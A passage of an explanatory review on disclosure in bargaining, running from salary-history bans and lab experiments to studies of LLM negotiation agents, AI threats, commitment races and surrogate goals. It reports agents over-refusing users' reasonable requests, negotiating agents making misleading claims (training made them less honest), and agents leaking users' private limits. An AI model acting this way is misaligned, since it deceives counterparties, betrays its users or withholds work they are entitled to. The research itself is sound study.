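Two applicants whose current salaries were $20,000 apart could therefore expect offers about $13,600 apart. Part of the gap reflects beliefs about skill, since recruiters were willing to pay more for the better-paid applicant. But disclosure changed recruiters' estimates of competing offers more than it changed what they would pay, which suggests that they also treated past pay as evidence about the applicant's bargaining position. In the version published in 2025, Agan and colleagues likewise report that higher disclosed pay raises offers, willingness to pay and estimates of outside options.

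Recruiters offered more to applicants who disclosed higher salaries but recommended them for the next stage less often, presumably because they looked expensive. Applicants who did not state a salary were called back more often but received lower offers, because recruiters assumed they had weaker skills and worse alternatives.

By January 2023, 21 American states and 21 local governments had banned employers, in some form, from asking about past pay. Barach and Horton cite early evidence from Benjamin Hansen and Drew McNichols that women's pay rose substantially relative to men's after California introduced its ban. This is consistent with employers having used low past pay to make low offers, though a statewide comparison cannot separate that from the law's other effects. The bans also don't prevent workers from volunteering their salaries. Cowgill, Agan and Gee (2024), in *The Gender Disclosure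 Gap*, surveyed American workers about their job searches and warn that well-paid workers may do this, leaving employers to draw conclusions about those who stay silent.

### Bargaining in the laboratory

In an early study by Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen, ten pairs of students divided 60 poker chips face to face. Each chip was worth one cent to one player and two cents to the other, and both knew this. Nash's solution doesn't depend on the units in which payoffs are measured, so it predicts that each player takes 30 chips. Instead, all ten pairs gave 40 chips to the player who got one cent per chip, so that both earned 40 cents.

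Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf then tested what happens when players do not know what a deal is worth to each other. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes their 1979 experiment, in which pairs bargained anonymously by computer over how to divide lottery tickets. A player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a personal cash prize, and if the pair could not agree, neither won anything. In some games, one player's prize was three times as large as the other's. Some pairs knew both prizes, while in others each player knew only their own.

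The table shows the first player's average lead in percentage points. A lead of 50 would mean the first player had 75% of the tickets.

| First player's prize | Second player's prize | Most the second player could take | Lead when both knew both prizes | Lead when each knew only their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $1.00 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1.00 | $1.00 | 60% | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 | $3.75 | 100% | 34.6 | −2.5 |
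| $1.25 | $3.75 | 60% | 21.6 | 2.5 |

When the prizes were secret, players split the tickets almost evenly. When both knew that one prize was larger, the player with the smaller prize got more tickets. If the pairs in the third row shared out all their tickets, disclosure lowered the expected winnings of the player with the $3.75 prize by about a third, from about $1.92 to $1.23, and raised the other player's from $0.61 to $0.84. These results come from only 11 pairs with full information and 8 without it.

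This loss differs from the one in the crisis model. A player with full information knew that the other would get nothing without a deal, yet the average deal was far from that limit. Neither player could make a final offer. The player with the smaller prize seems to have used the disclosed information to argue for equal winnings, and the other player partly gave in. So a party may have reason to hide how much it would gain from a deal even if its opponent already knows its walk-away point.

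It also matters whether people know what the other side knows. In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) varied which of the two players knew both prizes and whether this was common knowledge, meaning that each knew what the other knew, knew that the other knew this, and so on. Both factors affected the results. Across this line of experiments, between 10% and 20% of pairs failed to agree, apparently because information about payoffs can lead people to disagree about whether equal tickets or equal winnings is the natural split.

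Final offers produce something closer to an information rent. *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* describes an experiment in which buyers made offers to sellers who sometimes did not know what the good was worth to the buyer. Buyers who valued the good highly had to offer more when sellers knew this. When sellers did not know, these buyers offered less, in effect posing as buyers with low values, and the sellers accepted. Since the buyer made the offer, the pressure to raise it came from the seller's sense of fairness.

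People also hide their limits when hiding them cannot help. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reports that participants kept misstating what a deal was worth to them even when the rules made telling the truth their best choice, whatever the other side did. Some of the secrecy in real negotiations may therefore be habit, so it is weak evidence that disclosure would be harmful. In another experiment, people could ask each other about their goals over repeated negotiations. Most agreed to reveal them and reached better deals as a result.

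Peled, Gal and Kraus (2011), in *A Study of Computational and Human Strategies in Revelation Games*, let people choose whether to reveal their goals in a bargaining game. Two players each try to reach a goal square on a coloured board, and each step uses up a chip of the matching colour. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, and each leftover chip earns 5. Both players see the whole board and all the chips, but each knows only that the other's goal is in one of two places. Before bargaining, each decides whether to reveal the true location, and they cannot lie. One player then proposes an exchange of chips, which the other can accept or refuse. A player who refuses can make one final counteroffer.

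In one example, the players would score 70 and 90 points without a deal, but swapping two chips each would bring them to 195 and 205. Revealing a goal makes such a swap easier to find. It also prevents the player who reveals it from exaggerating how many chips they need, and lets the other player work out how much they would lose without a deal. Neither player knows at that stage who will make the final offer.

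The researchers used records of human play to build a computer agent that predicted which offers people would accept. People who had revealed their goal were more likely to accept a given offer, and the agent took advantage of this by making them offers that favoured itself. It scored higher and reached agreement more often than human players did. But it also made people better offers than they made each other, so someone who revealed a goal to the agent may have lost part of the surplus and still done better than against another person.

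## What AI agents do when they know the other side's limit

In 2026, several groups of researchers told language models exactly what the other side would accept, repeated the negotiation hundreds of times, and varied only who knew what. Knowing the other side's limit often did not help an agent when the agents haggled over several rounds, but several models took nearly everything when one agent could make a final offer.

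### When only one side knows

Miceli-Barone and colleagues had two copies of the same model haggle over cheap groceries, such as a kilo of rice or a can of tuna. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and the seller named a price at the same time and sent a short message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. If their prices never met, both got nothing. The seller's limit was always below the buyer's, so a deal was always possible. An agent that did not know the other's limit knew only the range it came from.

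The researchers ran 80 negotiations per model for each combination of what the two sides knew. The table shows an agent's average share of the surplus when neither side knew the other's limit, and when only the other side knew the agent's limit.

| Model | Buyer, neither knows | Buyer, only seller knows | Seller, neither knows | Seller, only buyer knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
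| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

In every case, an agent did better once the other side knew its limit, the opposite of what the theory predicts. When both sides knew both limits, the split was close to even, with buyers getting between 50% and 56%.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency of an opening figure to pull the final price towards it. In one negotiation over a six-pack of water, the buyer would pay up to $4.88 and knew that the seller would accept $3.03, but it opened at $3.50. The seller, which did not know the buyer's limit, asked for $4.75. They settled at $4.10, close to the midpoint of their opening prices, which gave the seller 58% of the surplus. An agent that knows both limits may aim for a price it considers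 reasonable, while its partner, which cannot tell where the middle is, starts near the end of the range. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by varying the opening prices.

Two features of the experiment also favoured the agent whose limit was known, though neither explains why the informed agent got less than half. Both sides named prices at the same time, so neither could make a final offer for the other to accept or refuse. In the crisis model, a known limit is so damaging because the informed side can make such an offer. And the uninformed agent's instructions did not mention that the other side knew its limit, so it had no reason to bargain less boldly.

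The informed agents tried to use their advantage by misleading the other side, but this did not win them better prices. Another language model rated their honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest). They averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, which means they mostly made misleading claims. For example, a seller might say that an offer barely covered its costs when the offer was well above them.

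Knowing the other side's priorities can be just as hard for AI agents to use. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had copies of the model Qwen3-235B negotiate a car sale with ten terms, including the price, the warranty and the delivery date. In some negotiations, one side received a ranked list of the other's priorities, but not its limit. The researchers scored each agent's result from 0 (its walk-away point) to 1 (its ideal outcome). When the seller learned the buyer's priorities, the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's loss is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the buyer's gain probably is not.

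The sellers had understood the information. In their written reasoning, they correctly named the buyer's main priorities, often early in the negotiation, but they then moved their offers towards what the buyer wanted without asking for enough in return. The final price was also much more closely tied to the first price named than to how much either side cared about price, which fits the anchoring account. Requiring each agent to write down a concession and a matching demand before every offer did not solve the problem. Among agents that knew each other's priorities, it raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20%.

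### When both sides know

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) studied mutual disclosure with ten models, again pairing copies of the same model. A buyer and a seller took turns sending messages about the price of one item. At the lowest level of disclosure, each knew only its own limit. At the middle level, they also knew that a profitable price existed. At the highest level, both knew both limits. The instructions told each agent to maximise its own payoff and said there was no reward for fairness.

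The researchers scored each negotiation by multiplying the two sides' gains and scaling the result so that an even split scores 1. If the buyer's limit is v, the seller's is c and the price is p, the score is 4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)². A negotiation that ends without a deal scores 0. In the used-car example, where the limits are $8,000 and $6,000, a price of $7,000 scores 1, a price of $7,500 scores 0.75, and a price of $7,900 scores 0.19. A low average can therefore mean that many negotiations failed or that one side took almost all the gains.

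With up to six messages, seven of the ten models scored higher under full disclosure than at the middle level. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol rose from 0.71 to 0.83, but GPT-5.1 fell from 0.77 to 0.57 and xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 0.71 to 0.17.

Grok 4.7's score fell under full disclosure, even though all its negotiations ended in a deal. Those deals scored 0.17 on average, compared with 0.89 at the middle level, where 80% of negotiations ended in a deal. Disclosure had the same two effects in the crisis model, where it ended the wars and let one side take the surplus. Judged only by total surplus, Grok 4.7 did better under full disclosure.

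The effect of full disclosure also depended on the size of the surplus. The researchers tested all six pairings of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3. When the surplus was small, full disclosure raised every pairing's score by 8 to 78 points out of 100, probably because the exact figures helped agents find a price that suited both. When the surplus was large, a deal was easier to find and there was more to compete for. Full disclosure then lowered the scores of the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 by 13 to 28 points.

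### When one agent can make a final offer

Erdogan and colleagues also ran a two-message version in which one agent named a price and the other could only accept or refuse it. When both limits were known, GPT-5.1 sellers that made the offer got 97.3% of the surplus in the deals they reached, compared with 68.8% at the middle level of disclosure. When the buyer made the offer, the sellers' share in agreed deals fell from 27.4% to 0.4%. Human proposers in the ultimatum game are usually far more generous.

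Other models also made lopsided deals. Under full disclosure with two messages, GPT-6 Sol's deals averaged a score of 0.06, about what a 98–2 split would score, and Claude Opus 5.5's averaged 0.24, about what a 94–6 split would score. With six messages, their deals were much more even, averaging 0.83 and 0.92.

In theory, the extra messages should make no difference. The number of messages was always even, so the agent that sent the first could also make the last offer. A rational agent would keep demanding almost everything until then, and its partner would have to accept or get nothing. Grok 4.7 came closest to this. Even with six messages, its sellers got 98.7% of the surplus when they went first and 17.4% when they went second. GPT-5.1 also became more aggressive once both limits were known. Of its 30 negotiations, 17 reached the last possible offer, compared with 5 of 30 at the middle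 level. In 13 of those 17, the agent demanded more for itself than in its previous offer.

The two-message game also helps explain the grocery experiment. In another version, Erdogan and colleagues gave the seller both limits and the buyer only its own. When the seller made the only offer, all ten models earned more as sellers than they did at the middle level of disclosure. When the buyer made the offer, knowing the buyer's limit did not raise the seller's earnings for nine of the ten models. The comparison is imperfect because the buyer also lost the assurance that a profitable price existed.

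### When everyone names a price at once

Mutual disclosure can also reduce the total gains from trade. Erdogan and colleagues set up auctions with three buyers and three sellers, each naming one price without seeing the others'. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on, and a pair traded if the bid at least matched the asking price. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when agents knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, but 64.1% when they knew the exact figures. Grok 4.7 fell from 97.4% to 62.1%, and nine of the ten models did worse overall.

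The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but the buyers now bid less than the sellers asked. Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and the seller's cost is 30. If each knows both figures, the buyer may bid 40 while the seller asks 70, so they don't trade and lose a surplus of 50. In the crisis model, disclosure ends war because only one state makes a demand. When both sides try to exploit what they know at once, their demands can be incompatible.

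One-sided knowledge did help the informed side in these auctions. In a smaller test with four models, sellers got a larger share of the gains when only they knew the exact figures, and a smaller share when only the buyers did. Unlike in the grocery experiment, everyone knew which side had the information, so the uninformed side may have named more cautious prices.

Knowing each other's exact values had mixed effects when two agents traded several units of two goods. GPT-6 Sol achieved 97.7% of the possible gains when each agent knew only which good the other preferred, but 90.8% when each knew the other's exact values. With the exact values, agents more often made counteroffers that increased their own gain but reduced the total. Claude Sonnet 5's share of the possible gains rose from 72.1% to 85.6%, partly because it found better trades. When there were ten goods and good trades were harder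 to find, knowing the exact values helped nine of the ten models.

In some of the two-good markets, the researchers also had a third copy of the model propose a trade that both sides could accept or refuse. For the four models they tried, this mediator came close to the largest possible total gain when it knew the exact values. But the mediator was told to maximise the total gain, while the negotiators were told to maximise their own, so the improvement did not come only from hiding the values from the negotiators.

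### Whether agents keep their users' limits secret

In these experiments, the researchers decided who knew what. In real markets, an agent learns its own user's limit and has to avoid giving it away. Project Deal, a week-long experiment by the AI company Anthropic in December 2025, shows how this might look in practice. About seventy employees told Claude agents what prices they hoped for or would accept, then let the agents buy and sell their belongings. The agents made 186 deals worth more than $4,000. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) cites Project Deal's finding that more capable agents sold for higher prices and bought for lower ones. Project Deal did not test disclosure, so the more capable agents' success does not show that they had worked out anyone's limit.

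Some agents reveal the limit when the other side presses them. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models on tasks in which an agent represents a user while someone else probes for private information. In one example, a car seller asks for $15,000 but would accept $12,000, and tells the agent to keep the lower figure secret. The buyer then asks the agent for the lowest price the seller would take. Nine of the models usually resisted such questions while still following their users' legitimate requests. On a fresh set of tasks, those nine revealed a private limit in 9% of runs and some fact they were supposed to withhold in 18%. These rates include tasks in which the agent had no limit to protect, and in two thirds of the runs the agent had special instructions on staying loyal to its user.

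Three other models never revealed a limit, but they refused reasonable requests, including their own users', in 82% of runs on the fresh tasks. Li and Shi tried better instructions and extra training, and found that each reduced one problem but worsened the other. They also report that *MAGPIE* (2025), a test of negotiations among several agents, found substantial leaks even when the instructions specified what to keep private.

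A leaked limit is not always exploited. In one of Miceli-Barone and colleagues' trials, neither side knew the other's limit, and a GPT-5.2 seller of bananas truthfully told the buyer that its minimum was $1.20. The buyer still agreed to pay $1.55, perhaps because sellers often make such claims falsely.

An agent's offers can also reveal its limit, even if it never states it. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) describes an agent negotiating a health insurance premium with a secret budget of $3,000. The agent makes large concessions at first, then smaller ones, and finally stops just short of $3,000. The insurer can work out the budget from this pattern even if cryptography hides the figure itself. The paper proposes randomising the agent's offers so that agents with similar budgets behave similarly, and proves a bound on how much the offers can then reveal.

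### Whether agents can learn to exploit a limit

If the informed agents in the grocery experiment merely bargained badly, training should help them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts a task and learns to favour behaviour that earns a high reward. Here the reward was the agent's share of the surplus. They trained one version to buy and another to sell, each against an untrained copy of the model. Only the agent in training knew the other side's limit.

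The table shows how much training changed an agent's average share of the surplus. The two figures in each cell come from two training algorithms.

| Who knew the other's limit | Trained buyer | Trained seller |
|---|---|---|
| Only the trained agent | +0.34, +0.37 | +0.31, +0.18 |
| Both | +0.22, +0.22 | +0.37, +0.30 |
| Neither | +0.14, +0.10 | −0.10, −0.28 |
| Only the untrained partner | +0.13, +0.10 | −0.06, −0.04 |

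Training helped most when the agent knew its partner's limit. Practice may explain part of this, since the first row matches the training conditions. But the trained seller gained even more when both sides knew each other's limits, a condition it had never practised. In the deals it closed, the trained seller got much higher prices whether or not it knew the buyer's limit. But when it did not know the limit, its average share fell, presumably because it asked for too much and lost sales.

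Some of the gain came from weak bargaining by the other side. One trained seller raised the average price slightly above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average. A buyer that refused every price above its limit would never lose money, even if the seller knew that limit exactly.

Training also made the agents less honest. On the 0-to-4 honesty scale, the trained buyer's rating fell by about 0.35 and the trained seller's by between 0.44 and 0.72, although nothing in the reward encouraged lying. A model trained to play both roles against itself did not learn to split the surplus evenly. Prices moved in the seller's favour and more negotiations failed, which destroyed up to 14% of the surplus when only one side knew the other's limit.

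Some larger models can use knowledge of the other side's limit without special training. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models negotiate prices with a simulated partner that followed fixed rules. Because the researchers knew the rules, they could calculate a near-optimal strategy and measure how far each model fell short of it. They then told some of the models the partner's limit, how urgently it wanted a deal and how tough it was. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 closed essentially the whole gap, and Claude Opus 4.6 closed about 70% of it. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model from 2024, barely improved.

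Claude Opus 4.7 is one of the models that lost ground in the grocery experiment when they knew their partner's limit. It ran without extended reasoning there, while in Zhang and colleagues' tests it had the highest available reasoning setting, knew more than the limit, and faced a program that followed fixed rules. Reasoning alone is unlikely to explain the difference in results, since GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 did reason in the grocery experiment and still got less than half. Zhang and colleagues report that in further tests, leading models closed only a limited part of the gap even when they had the hidden information.

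Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models, in which only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. The most capable models captured 98.9% of the possible surplus and never accepted a contract that lost them money. The least capable captured 91.0%, and in 19.2% of negotiations they accepted a contract that lost one side money. How the models divided the surplus depended more on which company had made them than on their general ability. When copies of the same model negotiated, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' models. A model may therefore concede a lot because of habits it acquired in training, even if it is otherwise very capable.

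AI agents' failure to exploit a known limit therefore seems to come more from habits learned in training and a lack of skill than from a lasting property of the agents. Each of Miceli-Barone and colleagues' training runs took at most a day on eight graphics processors, so a company that wanted a more ruthless negotiator could probably train one. It is less clear why GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 split the surplus fairly evenly in the six-message game after taking nearly all of it in the two-message game. They may have overlooked the power of the last offer, or the longer conversation may have led them towards a fair split. Erdogan and colleagues ran all their main tests with low reasoning effort, so the same models might take more of the surplus with more reasoning.

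## Threats fitted to a known decision procedure

A party whose limit is known may lose everything it stood to gain from a deal, but it ends up no worse off than if the other side had never approached it. A threat can leave it worse off than that. A restaurant owner who pays a swindler not to spread rumours loses money he would have kept if they had never met. How much he loses depends partly on what the swindler knows about how he responds to threats.

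### Telling a threat from a hard offer

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat as one party announcing that it will harm another unless it gets what it wants, although it would otherwise have no interest in causing that harm. In its example, a woman says she will spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob refuses, she has to waste money just to make him worse off.

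A car seller who will keep his car unless he gets $8,000 is making a hard offer, because he would also have kept it if the buyer had never turned up. In the crisis model, war is worth 0.4 to State 1, so State 1 is also making a hard offer if it warns that it will fight rather than accept 0.3. If it vows to fight rather than accept 0.6, it is making a threat, because war would leave it 0.2 worse off than the deal. Real cases are harder to classify, since outsiders rarely know what someone would have done if the other party had been absent. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, thinks it would be quite difficult for an AI system to tell threats from mutually beneficial trade.

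Like a final offer, a threat that would leave the threatener worse off if carried out is believable only if something binds them to it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that the ability to make commitments, which helps agents cooperate, also lets them make credible threats, which makes extortion easier. Such a commitment may be credible only if no human can reverse it, so people who want to make threats have a reason to hand the decision to an AI.

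### What the threatener gains by knowing the rule

In a hypothetical example, a threatener can inflict a harm of 10 on a target at a loss of 1 to itself. It makes a single demand and must carry out the threat if the target refuses. The target's decision procedure is a rule that sets the most it will pay.

A threatener with the target's code can exploit even a sensible-looking rule, such as paying whenever the payment is less than the harm. If the harm is 10, the threatener can test copies of the target, as the inspector did with State 2's agent, find that they pay even 9.9, and demand that amount from the real target. The target pays, and the threatener never has to carry out the threat. The code may be more useful to the threatener than the limit alone, because it also shows how the target would respond to other threats, including some that cost less to carry out.

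Now suppose the threatener cannot see the rule and thinks the most the target will pay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The target pays a demand of d with probability (10 − d)/10. Otherwise it refuses, and the threatener spends 1 on carrying out the threat. The threatener's average payoff is

(10 − d)/10 × d − d/10 × 1 = 0.9d − 0.1d².

The threatener's average earnings peak at about 2, where 0.9 − 0.2d = 0 and so d = 4.5. At that value of d, it carries out the threat 45% of the time.

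| Most the target will pay | Target's loss if its rule is secret | Target's loss if the threatener knows its rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anything below 10 | 4.5 | Almost 10 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Average over all limits | 6.98 | 5 |

Disclosure hurts targets that would pay more than 4.5 and helps those that would pay less. Without disclosure, a target that will pay at most 3 refuses a demand of 4.5 and suffers a harm of 10. If the threatener knows the target's rule, it demands 3 instead, and both do better. In the crisis model, however, no type of State 2 gained from disclosure, because a tough State 2 got its war payoff either way.

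A target that never pays gains the most from disclosure, because a threatener that knows this rule can expect only to lose 1 and so makes no threat. But a threatener that ignores the rule, disbelieves it, or commits to its threat before learning it will still inflict the full loss of 10 on the target.

If a fraction r of threateners are reckless in this way, a target that openly refuses to pay loses 10r on average. A target that would pay almost anything but keeps this secret loses 4.5. Open refusal is therefore better if fewer than 45% of threateners are reckless. This comparison assumes that both targets receive the same number of threats, although a target known to pay would probably attract more.

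The target can make threats unprofitable without refusing every time. It can pay a demand of d with a probability slightly below 1/(1 + d), which is about 18% for a demand of 4.5 and 10% for a demand of 9. This is Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers, applied to threats. If somebody threatens the target anyway with a demand of 4.5, it loses about 9 on average, instead of the 10 it would lose by always refusing.

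### Ransoms and insurance

Insurance raises the maximum a victim of extortion will pay, because the insurer bears the cost. Insured victims therefore have a reason to hide their policies, and criminals have a reason to look for them.

Ransomware groups lock or steal an organisation's data and demand money. In 2023, the security company Varonis described a note in which a group called HardBit asked victims to reveal how much insurance they had. The group argued that an insurer's negotiator would otherwise offer too little and the talks would fail. The argument is partly right, because a group that knows the limit is less likely to demand too much. But a victim that disclosed its limit could expect a demand for the full amount.

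In *Ransomware Economics* (2023), Tom Meurs and colleagues analysed several hundred attacks recorded by the Dutch police and a Dutch company that helps victims recover. Insured victims paid ransoms about 2.8 times as large as those uninsured victims paid. Attackers' knowledge of the policies may explain only part of this difference, because insured victims also have less reason to haggle. In *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (2023), Jamie MacColl and colleagues found evidence that attackers use stolen policies to set higher demands. They thought the claim that attackers deliberately target insured victims was overstated, and they found no compelling evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay.

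Kidnap insurers try hard to keep their policies secret. As the political economist Anja Shortland explains in *Kidnap* (2019), a customer who reveals that a policy exists can lose the cover. The insurer also reimburses the ransom afterwards instead of supplying the cash, so the family or employer has to raise the money and can truthfully say this is difficult. Negotiators advise them to raise their offers slowly and by shrinking amounts, which suggests to the kidnappers that there is little left to get. An AI agent can give away its budget through the same pattern of offers, but the negotiators use it to make the limit look lower than it is.

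Some governments instead announce that they will not pay. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman, 2017) compared how Western hostages fared under different policies. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from the European Union, where several governments were willing to make concessions, but only 25% of their American hostages. Citizens of countries that made concessions did not seem to be kidnapped disproportionately often. Many kidnappers may seize whichever foreigner they can reach, or want publicity as much as money. If so, they resemble the reckless threateners in the example, and a known refusal to pay does little to deter them.

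### When one side can simulate the other

In the worked example, only the threatener can read the other side's code. The result can change completely if the target can read the threatener's code instead. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* analyses games in which one player can pay to learn exactly what the other will do and then choose its best response.

Simulation helps both players when distrust is the only obstacle to a deal. In one example, Alice is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI is honest, she and the company share a profit of $50,000, but the company could have instructed it to take everything. Without simulation, she declines. If she can test the AI for $7,000, there is a stable outcome in which she tests it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without testing, while the company cheats only 7% of the time. Alice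 gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

In a game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, being able to simulate the other player can only help the player who does it. In other games, it can hurt both players. Suppose two people are considering starting a business, and one would keep her share of the profit in a password-protected account. If the other could simulate her choice of password, he would steal the money. She would foresee this and refuse to go into business with him.

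A potential victim of a threat may be better off not simulating the threatener. In a typical threat game, either the target gives in or the threatener backs down, and both outcomes are stable. If one player always simulates the other, the simulated player in effect moves first, because the simulator will adapt to whatever it finds. This removes the stable outcome that the simulator prefers. In the worked example, a threatener that reads the code of a target that never pays leaves it alone. But a target that reads the threatener's code and finds that it will certainly carry out the threat will pay if it cares only about its losses.

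These results assume that the simulator never carries out a threat when doing so would hurt the simulator itself. The model therefore leaves out the reckless threateners who make a firm rule harmful to follow.

It also assumes that simulation reveals the exact action, even if the other player chooses at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption, so the simulator learns only the probabilities. In its version of the trust game, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot. If the robot is honest, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. Otherwise, Bob keeps the loan.

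Alice would still lend to a robot that was honest 90% of the time, so Bob has no reason to build one that is always honest. He can lower its honesty to 83.3%, at which point lending is worth no more to her than walking away. But then she has no gain to cover the cost of the simulation, so she does not run it, and cooperation collapses. Bob's ability to leave Alice with no gain therefore hurts him too.

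A good alternative protects Alice, much as a second dealer protects a car buyer. Suppose she can also make a safer investment in which she and Bob each gain $10,000 if the robot is honest, and she loses $25,000 if it is not. Bob now gets the full loan only if his robot is honest at least 88% of the time. At that rate, Alice gains about $5,900 on average before the cost of simulation, so both can profit.

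This kind of simulation cannot make both players better off if the robot sees Alice's move before it acts. Bob can then build a robot that punishes every choice except the one he wants, and reading its code only tells Alice that she should give in. Bob can therefore push her down to what she could have guaranteed herself without his cooperation, so she has no reason to pay for the simulation. Randomness restores some privacy, since a partner who knows only that a password is random cannot steal the money. Kovařík and colleagues also prove that there is probably no quick general method for working out whether simulation will help in a given game.

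### The race to commit first

If a side can beat an opponent that adapts to it by committing to a firm and visible rule, each side has a reason to commit before learning the other's rule. In the worked example, a target that commits first to never paying loses nothing. If the threatener commits first to carrying out its threat regardless of the target's rule, a target that learns of this and compares the consequences pays almost 10. If both make these commitments without knowing the other's, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 1.

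Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worries that advanced AIs could fall into commitment races. He argues that agents that care only about future consequences are bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in and yield to anyone who has already made a credible threat. The outcome depends on how much each agent knows about the other when it commits, so an agent may feel pressure to commit before it has thought carefully. For example, two AIs might each resolve to punish bullying at any cost but define bullying slightly differently. When they meet years later, each sees the other's ordinary demand as bullying, and they go to war.

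In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between AI systems, imagines two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If neither can check the other's commitment in time, both may lock in 60%. Each could instead promise to back down if the demands clash, but an opponent that saw this promise could exploit it by demanding more.

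One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could make a devastating commitment just by changing its own code, and that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than humans. He also expects intelligent agents to race to commit first. Each would like to learn more before committing, but gains by committing while the other can still be influenced. He describes his claims as vague and weakly held.

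*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an AI could resist this kind of pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, leaving only the claim that the proposal might stop a small clash between commitments from turning into a disaster. It is still unclear whether real AI systems would race in this way.

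### Giving threateners a harmless target

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that makes an agent care about something harmless, so that others will threaten that instead of what really matters. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it the following year. In Baumann's example, an agent that fears death also comes to care strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Someone who wants the agent's money can then threaten to make the sphere. If the agent refuses to pay, the threatener makes a useless sphere instead of killing the agent.

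In the worked example, the target could decide to treat the threatener burning 1 unit of its own money as if it were a harm of 10. If the target's limit is still secret and the threatener demands 4.5, the target still pays 55% of the time and the threatener burns 1 the rest of the time, so the threatener earns as much as before. But the target no longer suffers any real harm when it refuses, so its average loss falls from 6.98 to 2.48.

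Surrogate goals remove the damage from threats that fail, but they do not stop successful extortion. If a target is known to pay anything below 10, the threatener can demand 9.9 to refrain from burning money, and the target will pay. Baumann acknowledges this and suggests combining surrogate goals with other defences.

Surrogate goals also work only if the threatener knows about the new goal and believes in it. The agent must therefore disclose its decision procedure, but it may be reluctant to do so once it has the goal, since disclosure invites threats. Baumann suggests announcing the change before making it, or building the goal into an AI system from the start. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that people usually judge what an agent cares about from what it does. If an agent with the surrogate goal of preventing platinum spheres spends nothing on preventing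 them, others have little reason to believe that it cares about them, but any money it does spend on this is wasted.

Another difficulty is that the threatener may have private information about its own costs. If the real threat costs it less to carry out than the surrogate one, it will still make the real threat. The target can make the surrogate threat more attractive, but, as Baumann points out, this weakens the target's bargaining position. In the worked example, the effect would be small. Even if carrying out the surrogate threat cost nothing, the best demand would rise only from 4.5 to 5 and the target's average payment from 2.48 to 2.5. In practice, a less costly threat might also attract more threateners. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem in more detail.

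Yudkowsky, who considered a similar idea independently, objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would have a reason to change its goals again. Once it truly cares about platinum spheres, it will want to protect them with another surrogate goal or stop caring about them. Baumann thinks the agent could avoid this by also caring about keeping its new goals, though he is unsure how to build such an agent.

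Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone makes either an ordinary threat or an equally costly threat to burn their own money, and they wanted models to give in to both equally often. Instructing the models to do this worked poorly. Training a model on examples worked best, and a three-step method came close behind. In that method, the model checks whether a scenario contains a threat to burn money, rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. If it saw the original, it might notice that nobody would get hurt and refuse to pay.

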